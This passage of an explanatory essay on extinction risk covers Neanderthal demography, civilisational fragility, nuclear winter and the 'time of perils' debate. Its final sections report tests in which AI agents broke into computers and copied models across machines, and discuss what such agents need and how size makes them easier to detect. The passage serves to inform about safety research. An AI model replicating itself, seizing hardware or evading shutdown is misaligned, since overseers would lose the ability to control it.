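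Hominins seem to have died out faster than other primates despite being unusually capable, which counts against the adaptability argument. But the evidence is thin because there were few hominin species, the primate rates come from family trees built with DNA instead of fossils, and some hominins may have evolved into later species rather than died out.

#### Why the Neanderthals disappeared

Neanderthals are the best comparison because they were so much like *Homo sapiens*. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* cites evidence that they ate a varied diet, made complex tools and behaved symbolically. They still disappeared about 40,000 years ago, though many living people carry some of their DNA.

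The human species that died out may have done so simply because there were so few of them. Small populations lose genetic variety through inbreeding, at a rate of about 1/(2*N*) per generation, where *N* is the number of breeding individuals. If a group never breeds with outsiders, it keeps only 37% of its variety after 100 generations when *N* is 50, but 99% when *N* is 5,000. Small populations also suffer from *Allee effects*, meaning that they grow more slowly because, for instance, mates are hard to find. A run of bad luck can then drive them extinct.

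In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) modelled these three factors. They concluded that small numbers alone might explain the extinction, even if Neanderthals had been identical to modern humans in mind, society and culture. The skeletons from El Sidrón in Spain fit this explanation, since their anomalies suggest inbreeding.

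*An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* presents demography as the main cause of the Neanderthals' extinction. This is compatible with competition, because *Homo sapiens* could have pushed Neanderthal numbers too low. Neanderthals had lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, apparently without ever being numerous, so small numbers alone don't easily explain why they vanished just as *Homo sapiens* spread through their territory.

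As an explanation for the extinction, climate change has a similar timing problem. The climate was swinging between cold and mild phases when Neanderthals disappeared, but they had already survived earlier ice ages and warm periods. In *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008) combined data from archaeological sites with climate simulations to work out where each species could live. They found that both species used similar environments, which supports their view that *Homo sapiens* displaced the Neanderthals. The overlap shows that the two species probably wanted the same places, but it doesn't show that one took them from the other.

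It is also unclear what advantage *Homo sapiens* had. *Living on the edge* lists better technology, greater cognitive ability, a broader diet and wider social networks as common suggestions, but notes that some prehistorians dispute that the first *Homo sapiens* in Europe were superior. *Where did the Neanderthals go?* adds warfare and new diseases, which could have killed Neanderthals even if *Homo sapiens* were no more capable.

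The advantage could have been tiny. If a population of 10,000 Neanderthals had shrunk by 0.1% a year, it would have died out in about 9,200 years. Archaeologists would struggle to tell whether such a small difference came from warmer clothes, a new infection or a slightly lower birth rate.

### What did the protecting

*Homo sapiens* could have survived because of individual intelligence, shared culture, large numbers or a wide geographic range. Comparing *Homo sapiens* with Neanderthals can't show which of these mattered, because the two species may have differed in all of them. Comparing different groups of *Homo sapiens* helps a little more.

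According to Clarkson and colleagues, *Homo sapiens* had reached Greece and the eastern Mediterranean by about 200,000 to 185,000 years ago. Yet genetic studies suggest that non-Africans today descend almost entirely from a population that left Africa only 70,000 to 52,000 years ago. Most of the earlier migrants must have died out, returned to Africa or been too few to leave much trace. In Europe, Neanderthals outlasted them. The early migrants belonged to the same species as the later ones, so individual intelligence probably doesn't explain why only the later ones succeeded, unless intelligence changed greatly in between.

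Population size and links between groups better explain the survival of the species as a whole. *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution* treats *Homo sapiens* as a network of populations that has covered Africa for 200,000 years. If one group in such a network dies out, its neighbours can resettle the area. Neanderthals also ranged widely, from Spain to Siberia, but they were spread thinly.

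A wide range gives less protection against a competitor that can live in the same places. Unlike an ash cloud, *Homo sapiens* could move into one valley after another and adjust to the conditions there. It wasn't necessarily a targeted threat, since the Neanderthals could have died out without anyone hunting down the last of them. If competition was the main cause of their extinction, it was a common-cause failure that gradually reached every Neanderthal refuge.

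Culture is especially hard to separate from population size. Suppose one person in 100 masters a difficult skill, such as making a good bow. A band of 25 has about a 78% chance of having no one with that skill, while a network of 1,000 people would have about ten who do. Larger populations are therefore less likely to lose what they know, and useful knowledge lets them feed more people and settle in more places.

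Individual intelligence helped make all this possible, but the Neanderthals' extinction suggests it wasn't enough. Nobody can test whether a large population and a worldwide range would have been enough with little intelligence, because no known human species had that combination.

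## Industrial civilisation and the dangers it makes

Large numbers and a wide range probably did more than individual intelligence to keep *Homo sapiens* alive, and industrial civilisation has greatly increased both. Perhaps a few million people were alive at the end of the last ice age. There are now more than eight billion, and a disaster that killed 99% of them would still leave about 80 million, very roughly the world's population 3,000 years ago.

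But most of those eight billion rely on factories, ships and power stations for their food. Added capability could therefore make the species harder to destroy while making its way of life easier to break. The species, its institutions (such as states, courts and banks) and its industry (the ability to produce things like fertiliser, electricity and medicines) can have different fates. The fall of the Western Roman Empire in the fifth century never endangered the species, but it ended a government that had ruled tens of millions of people, and the city of Rome eventually lost more than nine-tenths of its population.

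### Complexity and its costs

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued in 1988 that the way societies solve problems makes them vulnerable. A society facing invaders or bad harvests adds soldiers, officials, canals and taxes. The early additions usually repay their cost many times over, but later ones cost more and achieve less. Rome's first conquests paid for themselves in plunder. Later emperors had long frontiers to defend and few rich neighbours left to conquer, so they raised taxes and put less silver in the coins, which were only a few per cent silver by about 270. A society in that position has little in reserve when the next shock comes.

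Tainter's theory fits Rome well, but nobody knows how to measure the return on complexity in advance, so the theory explains past collapses better than it predicts new ones. He expected any future collapse to be global, because today a failing state's neighbours would prop it up or absorb it.

The risk researcher David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, explains how complexity could lead to such a collapse. Suppose a system needs all of its *N* parts, and each part fails in a given year with probability *F*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fails is:

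P(system fails) = 1 − (1 − *F*)ᴺ

If *F* is 1%, a system with 50 parts has a 39% chance of failing in a year, and one with 200 parts has an 87% chance. This is the reverse of the calculation for refuges, where a population survives if any one refuge does.

Real systems do better when they have substitutes. A traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and a farmer whose horse died could often borrow one from a neighbour. A modern farm may rely on satellite positioning, specialised chips and software on distant servers. If the servers fail, the neighbours lose the software too. The risk of such common-cause failures can also go unnoticed until a disaster. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory.

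Manheim contrasts engineered systems with ecosystems, where several different species often do the same job. Engineers usually provide a backup nearly identical to the original, so one flaw can disable both. A firm also has little reason to pay for more safety than it needs itself, because it can lose no more than its own business, even if its failure would bring down others.

He suggests that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, fragility will rise until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. The rarity of failures could make this worse, because people would keep adding new layers for decades while the old equipment and skills disappeared. By the time something broke, there might be no simpler system to go back to.

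This depends on fragility continuing to rise, and Manheim acknowledges that it might not. Engineers have designed computer networks to be resilient, and a richer world could afford more spare capacity. People can also send help through the links that spread failures. Famines kill a much smaller share of people today than they did in the nineteenth century, partly because ships can bring grain to places where the harvest has failed. In 2020 the Covid pandemic disrupted trade and governments closed borders, yet the world harvested more cereals than in any earlier year. This was a mild test because nearly all farm workers survived, but it counts against the idea that food production is already close to collapse.

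### Is intelligence the only trait that endangers its owner?

Klotz goes further than Manheim, arguing that general intelligence appears to be the only biological strategy that creates existential threats to the species that has it. Physics produced nuclear weapons as well as power stations, and the skills that can cure a disease can also create one. He adds that *Homo sapiens* took about 290,000 years to develop farming but only about 10,000 more to develop nuclear weapons, and he infers that other intelligent species would probably endanger themselves just as quickly.

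Cyanobacteria are one of Klotz's examples of safe, long-lived simplicity, but an awkward one, because the oxygen they release may have poisoned much of the life on Earth when it began to build up in the air about 2.4 billion years ago. Oxygen damages cells without defences against it, and most life at the time had probably never needed any. Microbes leave too few fossils for anyone to count the losses. But the change was slow enough for selection to produce defences, and microbes that cannot tolerate oxygen still live in mud, deep rock and animal guts.

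In 2005 Robert Kopp and colleagues proposed that oxygen from cyanobacteria had destroyed much of the methane that kept the planet warm, causing an ice age that may have covered nearly the whole Earth. Klotz could reply that the cyanobacteria harmed other organisms, not themselves, but such an ice age would have threatened them too. The dating is uncertain, and the cyanobacteria survived, but simple organisms can change a whole planet without intelligence.

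Evidence from single populations is firmer. In 2018 Christoph Ratzke and colleagues grew soil bacteria that changed the acidity of their surroundings so much that the entire population died. Reindeer did something similar on St Matthew Island, off Alaska, where people introduced 29 of them in 1944. By 1963 there were about 6,000, and they had eaten most of the lichen they relied on in winter. Three years later only 42 were alive, and the population later died out. Both species survived because they had populations elsewhere, but a species confined to that flask or island would have gone extinct.

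Among traits that can harm their owners, intelligence seems unusual in how many dangers it creates and how quickly they can reach everyone. It also lets its owners notice a danger and respond to it. The reindeer could not monitor the lichen and limit their births, but chemists warned in 1974 that certain industrial gases would damage the ozone layer, and governments agreed in 1987 to cut their use. Klotz thinks people create such dangers faster than they learn to control them. The nuclear record is mixed, since the number of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s but about 12,000 remain.

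Klotz also suggests that the lack of any sign of alien civilisations fits his view, because intelligent species may tend to destroy themselves. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, estimates how many civilisations are sending radio signals in our galaxy. On optimistic assumptions about how often life and intelligence arise, the number is about 0.01 times the number of years each one lasts. If they last 100 to 200 years, there are only one or two at a time, so the silence is unsurprising. But Garrett notes that biologists often put the chances of life and intelligence many orders of magnitude lower. If the chances are ten million times lower, there would be only 0.001 civilisations on average, even if each lasted a million years. The silence is therefore very weak evidence about whether intelligent species destroy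 themselves.

### A severe nuclear war

Nuclear war is the best-studied danger that people have made for themselves. Most of the deaths would probably come from hunger after the attacks. Burning cities would send up soot, and if enough of it reached the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out, it could block sunlight for years, an effect called *nuclear winter*.

In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated how many people would starve after a nuclear war. They used a climate model to work out how 5 to 150 million tonnes of soot would change temperature, rain and sunlight, and other models to estimate the resulting harvests and fish catches. They then calculated how many people each country could feed if international trade stopped. The table gives three of their six main scenarios.

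| War | Soot in the stratosphere | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 larger weapons | 37 million tonnes | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| Russia, the United States and allies, 4,400 weapons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

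Three to four years after the largest war, the world's main crops would provide about 90% fewer calories. A few countries, notably Australia and New Zealand, might still feed their own people.

Assuming that all trade ends and that farmers don't switch to hardier crops raises the death tolls. But the calculation also lowers them by assuming that each country rations its food almost perfectly, giving as many people as possible just enough to live on, and by leaving out shortages of fuel and fertiliser. The worst case would be by far the greatest disaster in human history and would probably destroy many states, but it would still leave more than a billion people alive.

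#### How much soot would rise

Xia and colleagues took the amounts of soot from earlier work, and this is the most disputed part of the calculation. The soot that matters is roughly:

soot = fuel burned × share that turns into soot × share that reaches the stratosphere

Errors multiply. If each of the three is half as large as assumed, 150 million tonnes becomes about 19 million.

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a fire in an area modelled on suburban Atlanta. Very little soot reached the stratosphere, and they concluded that a war with 100 small nuclear weapons would barely affect the climate. Alan Robock, a co-author of the 2022 study, and his colleagues replied that a suburb with widely spaced houses has much less to burn than a crowded Indian or Pakistani city. In 2020 researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that the effect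 depended on the amount of fuel. With little fuel, the smoke stayed low and soon washed out, but with a lot of fuel it rose high enough to cool the planet for several years.

In 2017, wildfires in western Canada put about 0.3 million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed it and lifted it higher, as the nuclear winter models predict. This suggests that the models treat rising smoke correctly. But the smoke weighed only about one five-hundredth as much as the soot in the largest scenario, and forests don't burn like cities, so how much soot a nuclear war would put into the stratosphere remains uncertain. If the critics are right, far fewer people would starve, which would make extinction from nuclear winter even less likely.

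#### Food without normal sunlight

Capability also gives people ways to feed themselves during a nuclear winter. The engineer David Denkenberger and others have studied foods that need little or no sunlight, such as protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas, and sugar made from wood. In 2024 Florian Jehn and colleagues modelled seaweed farms in tropical seas after a nuclear war. They estimated that within about 9 to 14 months the farms could grow the equivalent of 45% of the food people need. Much of the seaweed would have to go to animals and biofuel, because it contains so much iodine that people can't live on it.

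These plans illustrate the adaptability argument, because no other species could invent a new food supply in the middle of a disaster. But they rely on working factories, ports and trade, so the more industry a war destroys, the less capable survivors are of dealing with the consequences. A seaweed farm, for example, needs a lot of rope, and a country that has lost its power stations may not be able to make any.

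### Whether survivors could rebuild

Luisa Rodriguez, who has researched civilisational collapse, argued in 2020 that even extreme losses would probably not lead to extinction within the following decades. In one of her cases, a disaster kills 99.99% of people, leaving about 800,000 survivors out of eight billion, probably in many separate groups. They could live on stored food while they relearned how to farm or forage. If the disaster left the stores intact, a day's food for eight billion would feed 800,000 for about 27 years, though most of it would rot or be out of reach. A nuclear winter would be harder to survive, since people would eat the stores before they died.

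Haydn Belfield, who has studied existential risk at Cambridge, considers both whether a global collapse would end in extinction and whether the survivors could recover from it. People could survive as farmers for thousands of years without rebuilding industry. Growing at 1% a year, a population of 800,000 would reach eight billion in about 930 years. At 0.1%, closer to the growth rate of many past farming societies, it would take about 9,200 years.

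The survivors would have advantages over the first farmers. They would inherit crops and livestock that took thousands of years to breed, and ruins full of refined metal. Millions of books would survive in places nobody had bombed. Just knowing that germs cause disease, or that a moving magnet can produce electricity, would save centuries of work. But books do not preserve skills that people learn through practice, and a small group has no use for most specialists. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical calculator, the Antikythera mechanism, about 2,000 years ago, and nobody is known to have made anything as complex for more than a thousand years afterwards.

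Fuel depletion is the main reason to think a second industrial revolution would be harder than the first. British miners began with coal near the surface, and some of the earliest steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal. Much of that coal is gone, and most of the remaining oil can't be reached without advanced equipment. Still, about a trillion tonnes of usable coal remain, some of it in huge open pits. Brazil makes some of its iron with charcoal instead of coal, and rivers can generate electricity. So fuel depletion would probably slow a recovery rather than prevent it. Recovery would get harder if a civilisation collapsed and rebuilt several times, because each rebuilding would burn more of the coal.

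Failing to rebuild industrial civilisation would not immediately threaten the species. *Homo sapiens* survived for a long time without industry, which suggests that people without it face a very low natural risk of extinction. But they could not deflect an asteroid or leave the Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable.

### Whether the danger will pass

Many people who think the risk of extinction is high today also expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils". On this view, a young technological civilisation gains the power to destroy itself before it learns restraint, but becomes much safer if it survives for a few centuries. Capability would then make the species easier to destroy at first and harder later.

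Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, objects that nobody has given a good argument for the second half of this story, the fall in risk. The fall matters because if the chance of extinction stayed at *r* every year forever, the expected survival time would be about 1/*r* years.

| Yearly risk *r* | Expected survival | Chance of surviving 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
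| 1 in 450 (20% a century) | 450 years | About 1 in 5 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 (9.5% a century) | 1,000 years | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (0.1% a century) | 100,000 years | 90% |

Thorstad measures risk per century and uses 20% as his example of a pessimistic estimate. If the risk stays that high, humanity has little future left, however well it does in the next few decades. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% would then add only about ten years to humanity's expected survival.

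The result is very different if the risk falls. Suppose it is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century afterwards. The chance of getting through the dangerous period is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and expected survival rises to about 64,000 years. The same cut in this century's risk now adds about 1,600 years. (Thorstad's text gives a figure ten times larger, but his formula and his table agree with this one.) If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, however, expected survival is only about 1,600 years. For the result to change this much, the danger has to pass soon and the risk afterwards has to be very low.

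Pessimists usually argue that the risk is high because technology has become so destructive. Thorstad points out that, if so, more powerful technology could make it higher still. He considers whether growing wisdom, wealth or space settlement could reverse this.

The argument from wisdom is that people will become more cooperative and patient. Thorstad replies that even complete unity would not reduce risk enough. He argues that a country with 5% of the world's people would care at most 20 times as much about extinction if it governed everyone. Only India and China are that large, not "many" countries as he says, but this hardly affects the argument. The United States, with about 4%, would care 25 times as much, while cutting the risk from 20% a century to 0.1% requires a 200-fold reduction.

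Thorstad thinks the argument from wealth is the best of the three. Leopold Aschenbrenner modelled an economy in which people work either on consumption, *C*, or on safety, *H*, and the risk at any time is:

risk = constant × *C*^ε / *H*^β

The exponents ε and β set how strongly each one affects the risk. As people grow richer, an extra meal or a bigger house matters less to them, and they have more to lose by dying, so they should move more of their work into safety. If *H* grows fast enough, the risk falls towards zero.

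But the dangers that worry pessimists most, such as engineered diseases, come from new technology more than from consumption. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a method for steering asteroids away from the Earth could also steer one towards it. The model also describes what a society should spend on safety, but real governments tend to leave that spending to one another. These are good reasons to doubt that risk will fall automatically with wealth, but they don't show that it will stay high.

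#### Replies to Thorstad

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes continuing risks, such as nuclear war, which last as long as the weapons exist, from the one-time risk of a transition, such as the arrival of an AI far more capable than people. Surviving a transition may end most of the danger, so assuming that every later century will be as risky as this one overstates the long-run risk. This argument holds only if new technologies do not keep bringing new transitions.

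The article also argues that nobody knows *r*, and that this uncertainty makes long survival more likely than the average risk suggests. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is then about 18%, nearly all of it from the lower risk. Averaging the two risks first would give only 0.4%. Thorstad's objection is strongest against people who are confident that the risk is high and will stay high.

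In the forum discussion *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one reader asks why predicting a fall in risk should need more justification than predicting permanent danger. The reader argues that the risk must have been low for most of human history, so pessimists already believe it has risen sharply, and that "it will stay high for ever" is also a prediction. That is fair, but a lack of evidence for either prediction does not show that the risk will fall soon or far enough. Another reader replies that the risk could also keep rising, or go up and down.

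Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period by managing the other threats. A reader of Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's later paper objects that this possibility is the main reason most people expect the risk to fall. The omission is serious, though pessimists also count AI among the largest dangers.

### What settling space would protect against

Spreading beyond Earth is the most concrete reason to expect the risk to fall. An asteroid or a supervolcano can devastate one planet, but two planets are very unlikely to suffer such a disaster at about the same time.

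Thorstad accepts this but notes that natural disasters make up very little of the total risk in Ord's estimates. He argues that a small colony on Mars is unlikely to be a serious obstacle to a misaligned AI able to take control of the Earth. People could also carry an engineered disease there. A settlement therefore gives much less protection against an agent that can follow people there than against a local disaster.

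*Space settlement and the time of perils*, another forum critique of Thorstad, replies that some settlers would deliberately cut themselves off. A computer virus or a manipulative message works only if someone receives it, so a colony that refused all contact might escape these threats. Commenters answered that an AI could send a machine instead, and that a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. An AI might have no reason to bother with a remote colony, but then it might also leave remote islanders on Earth alone.

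Distance gives more protection between stars. Even a pursuer travelling close to the speed of light would take years to arrive, which could give a warned settlement time to prepare. People are nowhere near able to travel between stars, so settling around other stars cannot reduce the risk soon.

Garrett is more hopeful about settlements within the solar system. He thinks people on one planet could survive an AI disaster on another and learn from it. But he expects AI to surpass human abilities within decades, while a self-sustaining settlement could take centuries. Until then, a colony would rely on supplies from Earth and might die out soon after people on Earth did. Even a self-sufficient colony would need advanced machinery to provide air and water. People on Mars would therefore die if they lost their industry, whereas people on Earth could go back to farming.

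## Computer worms and AI agents that can copy themselves

Software depends on industry as completely as a colony on Mars would, because every program needs a computer and electricity. A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and it doesn't need to be able to reason. An *AI agent* is a program that uses an AI model to plan and carry out tasks. An agent can change its plan when something goes wrong, but it needs much more powerful hardware than a worm does.

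### Conficker kept going without its author

The worm Conficker appeared in November 2008, about four weeks after Microsoft published a fix for the Windows flaw that the worm used. Many people hadn't installed the fix. A year later, between 5 and 13 million computers had the worm, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history of the response written for the US Department of Homeland Security. The range is wide because researchers counted internet addresses, and one computer can use several.

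A computer infected with Conficker mostly spread the worm and waited for instructions. Every day it tried to contact web addresses from a new list of 250. The worm's author had to register only one of them to send instructions, so defenders had to block them all. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group to do this. In early 2009 the author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day and could also pass updates directly between infected machines. The group had less than three weeks to arrange blocks with more than 100 countries. It largely succeeded, but nearly a million machines had already received the new version.

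Conficker's author made all of these changes, releasing five main versions in five months. The worm made exact copies of itself, so it could not evolve as bacteria do. It stopped changing once the group had cut the author off, so its later history shows how long simple software can last when nobody is improving it.

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used the logs of servers that infected machines were still trying to reach. Nearly a million machines had the worm after six years. In the median country, the number of infections *t* weeks after the peak was:

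infections = peak × *e*^(−0.009*t*)

This is a fall of 37% a year, so infections halved about every 18 months. At that rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one. Dark Reading (2012) reports that the worm was still spreading through businesses more than three years after its release, mainly by using weak or stolen passwords.

Several countries had set up national centres to warn people with infected computers and help them clean up, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster there. They suggest that some internet providers ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous. The worm survived on neglected computers, much as polio survives in villages that vaccinators can't enter.

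The working group still achieved its main aim of stopping the worm's author from using the infected machines for something worse than selling fake antivirus software. It contained Conficker without eradicating it. The remaining infections left some danger, because a computer that one worm can infect is often open to others. Asghari and colleagues found that 6% to 15% of the machines in a newer criminal network also had Conficker, depending on how they matched the addresses.

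### Emotet came back because people rebuilt it

Emotet spread through waves of spam email, and the gang behind it used infected computers to install other malicious software. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of its servers (Eurojust, *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action*, 2021). In April, they used those servers to uninstall Emotet from the infected computers. According to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*, this effectively wiped it out, which nobody ever managed to do with Conficker.

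A new version appeared on 14 November 2021 on computers already infected with another malicious program, TrickBot, according to The Hacker News (2021). TrickBot had also survived a takedown. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues, of the security company Check Point, report that several companies shut down 94% of its core servers in October 2020, yet it was the most widespread malware family by the following May.

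Emotet was active again within ten months of losing nearly every copy, but the old copies probably had nothing to do with its return. People with the skill to rebuild it were still free, and TrickBot gave them a way to get it back onto computers. Both Emotet and Conficker relied on people for all their planning, and Conficker, after losing its author, lingered for years without doing much.

An AI agent could in principle notice that defenders had found some of its copies, work out how they did it, and move the rest. Whether it could do this for long depends on what it needs to keep running.

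### What an agent needs

To copy itself, an agent first needs its *weights*, the stored numbers that make up a model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models private, so an agent running on one of these models would have to steal them. Developers of *open-weight* models publish theirs for anyone to download. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a replica as complete only if the agent has copied the weights, its application code and the software environment they run in.

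The agent also needs suitable hardware, and money for rent or electricity unless it steals the use of that hardware. It then has to keep itself running as machines break, accounts expire, and people notice odd activity and shut it down. Conficker avoided most of these problems by using so little of each computer that its owner rarely noticed.

A model can outlast every running agent that uses it. Its weights can sit on a disk without power for years, like a dried tardigrade. Once a developer has published a model, copies may be on thousands of disks, and nobody can realistically delete them all. But if every running copy of an agent stopped, the agent would return only if a person or another program restarted it, as people did with Emotet.

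### Tests of self-copying

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures some of these abilities with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations it introduced in 2025. The tasks include buying computing power and passing the identity checks that financial services require. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60%.

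The institute warns that its tasks are simpler than the real ones, and it thought the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. An agent would have to complete several steps in order without anyone noticing. If there were four steps and it had an independent 60% chance at each, it would complete all of them 13% of the time (0.6⁴). The models were weakest at the later steps, copying themselves onto new hardware and keeping access to it. But an agent that fails at one step can sometimes try again, which would raise its chances. The tests measure what models can do when asked, and the institute had found no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

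In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, reported a test in which it told AI agents to break into computers with deliberate security flaws and start a working copy of a model there. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 33% of attempts, according to Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF*. In one run, after a single instruction, it spread across four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped it after three copies.

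Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, but it installed Qwen rather than itself because Palisade had no access to Claude's weights. Any further spread would have depended on Qwen, which had a much lower success rate.

A success rate of 33% may or may not be enough for a population of agents to grow. If each attempt produces a working copy with probability *p*, and a copy makes *k* attempts on average before somebody shuts it down, the average number of new copies it makes is:

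*R* = *p* × *k*

The population grows only if *R* is above one, so an agent with *p* = 0.33 has to make more than three attempts. An older and larger Qwen model that Palisade tested, with *p* = 0.19, would need more than five. Conficker probably failed on the great majority of computers it tried, but it could try huge numbers of them because each attempt used almost no resources. An agent is more like a slow-breeding mammal, whose population shrinks if many of its young die. Better monitoring would lower both *p* and *k*.

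Palisade's test probably made *p* look too high. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who was not involved, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and said the results might look much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. tportal's *AI modeli sami provaljivali u računala i širili se bez ljudske pomoći* says the researchers also noted that most real networks have defences that could block the attacks. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, nevertheless told The Guardian that the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. His team's test doesn't show this, because nobody was trying to shut the agents down.

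Anthropic ran its own tests and published a warning in October 2026. With some security steps removed, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Reuters also reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could replicate but struggled to complete every step. This fits Palisade's result fairly well, since its 27-billion-parameter model failed two times in three.

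### A worm fits almost anywhere

The space a model takes up is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the number of bytes used to store each one. Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026, has 1.05 trillion parameters, so at one byte each it takes up 1.05 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips have 141 gigabytes of memory each, so eight of them hold 1.128 terabytes. The parameters would take up 93% of that, and running the model requires some of the rest.

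A worm takes up kilobytes. The table's figures are based on assumed values of 100 kilobytes for the worm, one byte per parameter for the models, and 100 megabits per second for the connection.

| | Size | Time to send one copy | Hardware it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 100 kilobytes | Under a hundredth of a second | Almost any computer with the right flaw |
| Model with 27 billion parameters | 27 gigabytes | 36 minutes | One powerful graphics processor |
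| Model with 1.05 trillion parameters | 1.05 terabytes | 23 hours | Eight data-centre chips |

The largest model is about ten million times the size of the worm. Conficker could run on any of millions of old, neglected office computers. A trillion-parameter model needs expensive machines, and the owners usually want to know what those machines are doing. More capable agents therefore have fewer places to survive, which supports the fragility argument.

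A model's size also makes copying easier to detect. O'Reilly pointed out that moving 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every newly hacked machine would be very noticeable. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, likewise expects the size of current models to make secret spread easy to detect, although he adds that better hardware and algorithms may change this. The objection is weaker in data centres that already handle AI models, where transfers of this size may be routine. On a connection 100 times faster, the trillion-parameter model would take only 14 minutes to copy.

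An agent may not need to copy its weights to every computer it controls. It could run in one place and control many other computers through small programs, as Emotet's operators did. This would give it much of a worm's reach, but if defenders found the machine with the weights, they could disable everything that relied on it.

### Whether smaller models remove the limit

Small models keep improving, so an agent may soon need fewer than a trillion parameters. Anthropic warns that cheap, freely available models may be only months away from spreading on their own across household devices such as smart televisions and ovens (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*).

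Memory is the obvious difficulty. Developers can compress a model to about half a byte per parameter, at some cost to its accuracy. A television with 4 gigabytes of memory could then hold at most 8 billion parameters, with no room for anything else. To run on it, a model would need to match the abilities of today's 27-billion-parameter models at less than a third of the size. An oven has far less memory. Small models have improved fast enough that this can't be ruled out for televisions, but "months" sounds too soon. An agent whose model ran elsewhere could still make use of household devices.

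Hintze's results also suggest that very small models can't yet copy themselves. He asked models to write a short program that trains a tiny language model to produce the same program again, so that the cycle can repeat. Five leading models from large developers and two open-weight models succeeded. The smallest was Qwen3.6-27B, which also spread across four computers in Palisade's test. None of the smaller models he ran on his own machines could do it. Writing such a program is a different skill from breaking into a computer, but in both tests the smallest model known to succeed has 27 billion parameters.

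Open-weight models make it easier for an agent to obtain weights. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that these models trail the best private ones by four to eight months, depending on the measure, and in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of about four months. If that continues, an agent will not have to steal a company's best model, because something nearly as good will be free to download within a year. Open-weight models help less with the hardware problem, because the strongest ones are also very large.

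### Copies that cannot evolve

Bacteria survive drugs because a few of them differ from the rest. An agent that copies its weights exactly produces no such variation, so selection cannot act on the copies. The copies also share the same flaws, which exposes them to common-cause failure. A trick that works on one will probably work on the others, and a sign that reveals one may reveal them all.

An agent could try to create variety by changing its weights slightly each time it copies itself. Hintze tested this with a language model of only 10,761 parameters that wrote a program to copy and alter its own weights. He evolved 400 populations under four mutation rates, selecting for performance at a simple game of catching blocks. The models started at 50% correct, reached an average of 57% to 60%, and then stopped improving.

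At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because mutations broke the copying program faster than selection could remove the broken versions. Twelve populations survived because a small error turned part of the instruction for making mutations into a comment, which a computer ignores. Programs with this error copied themselves perfectly. Because none of their offspring were broken, selection favoured them and they took over, even though they had stopped evolving and could not adapt later.

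These were tiny models, and real ones might behave differently. Hintze also had a real model with 0.6 billion parameters teach a new one from scratch, which took about two days on one H200 GPU. The new model beat chance on standard tests by only about a third as much as its parent did. His best-fitting curve levels off at 41% even with 50 times as much training, although a straight line fitted the measured results equally well. Each further generation would probably lose more.

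Adaptation by selection therefore looks like a poor strategy for large AI agents, at least for now. They would have to rely on foresight, which doesn't require changing their weights. After a single failure, an agent can write new software or move to another machine, and tell its other copies what happened. Hintze thinks the most promising route is for a model to copy its weights and then train the copy further on material it has chosen, but he did not test this.

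### Paying the rent

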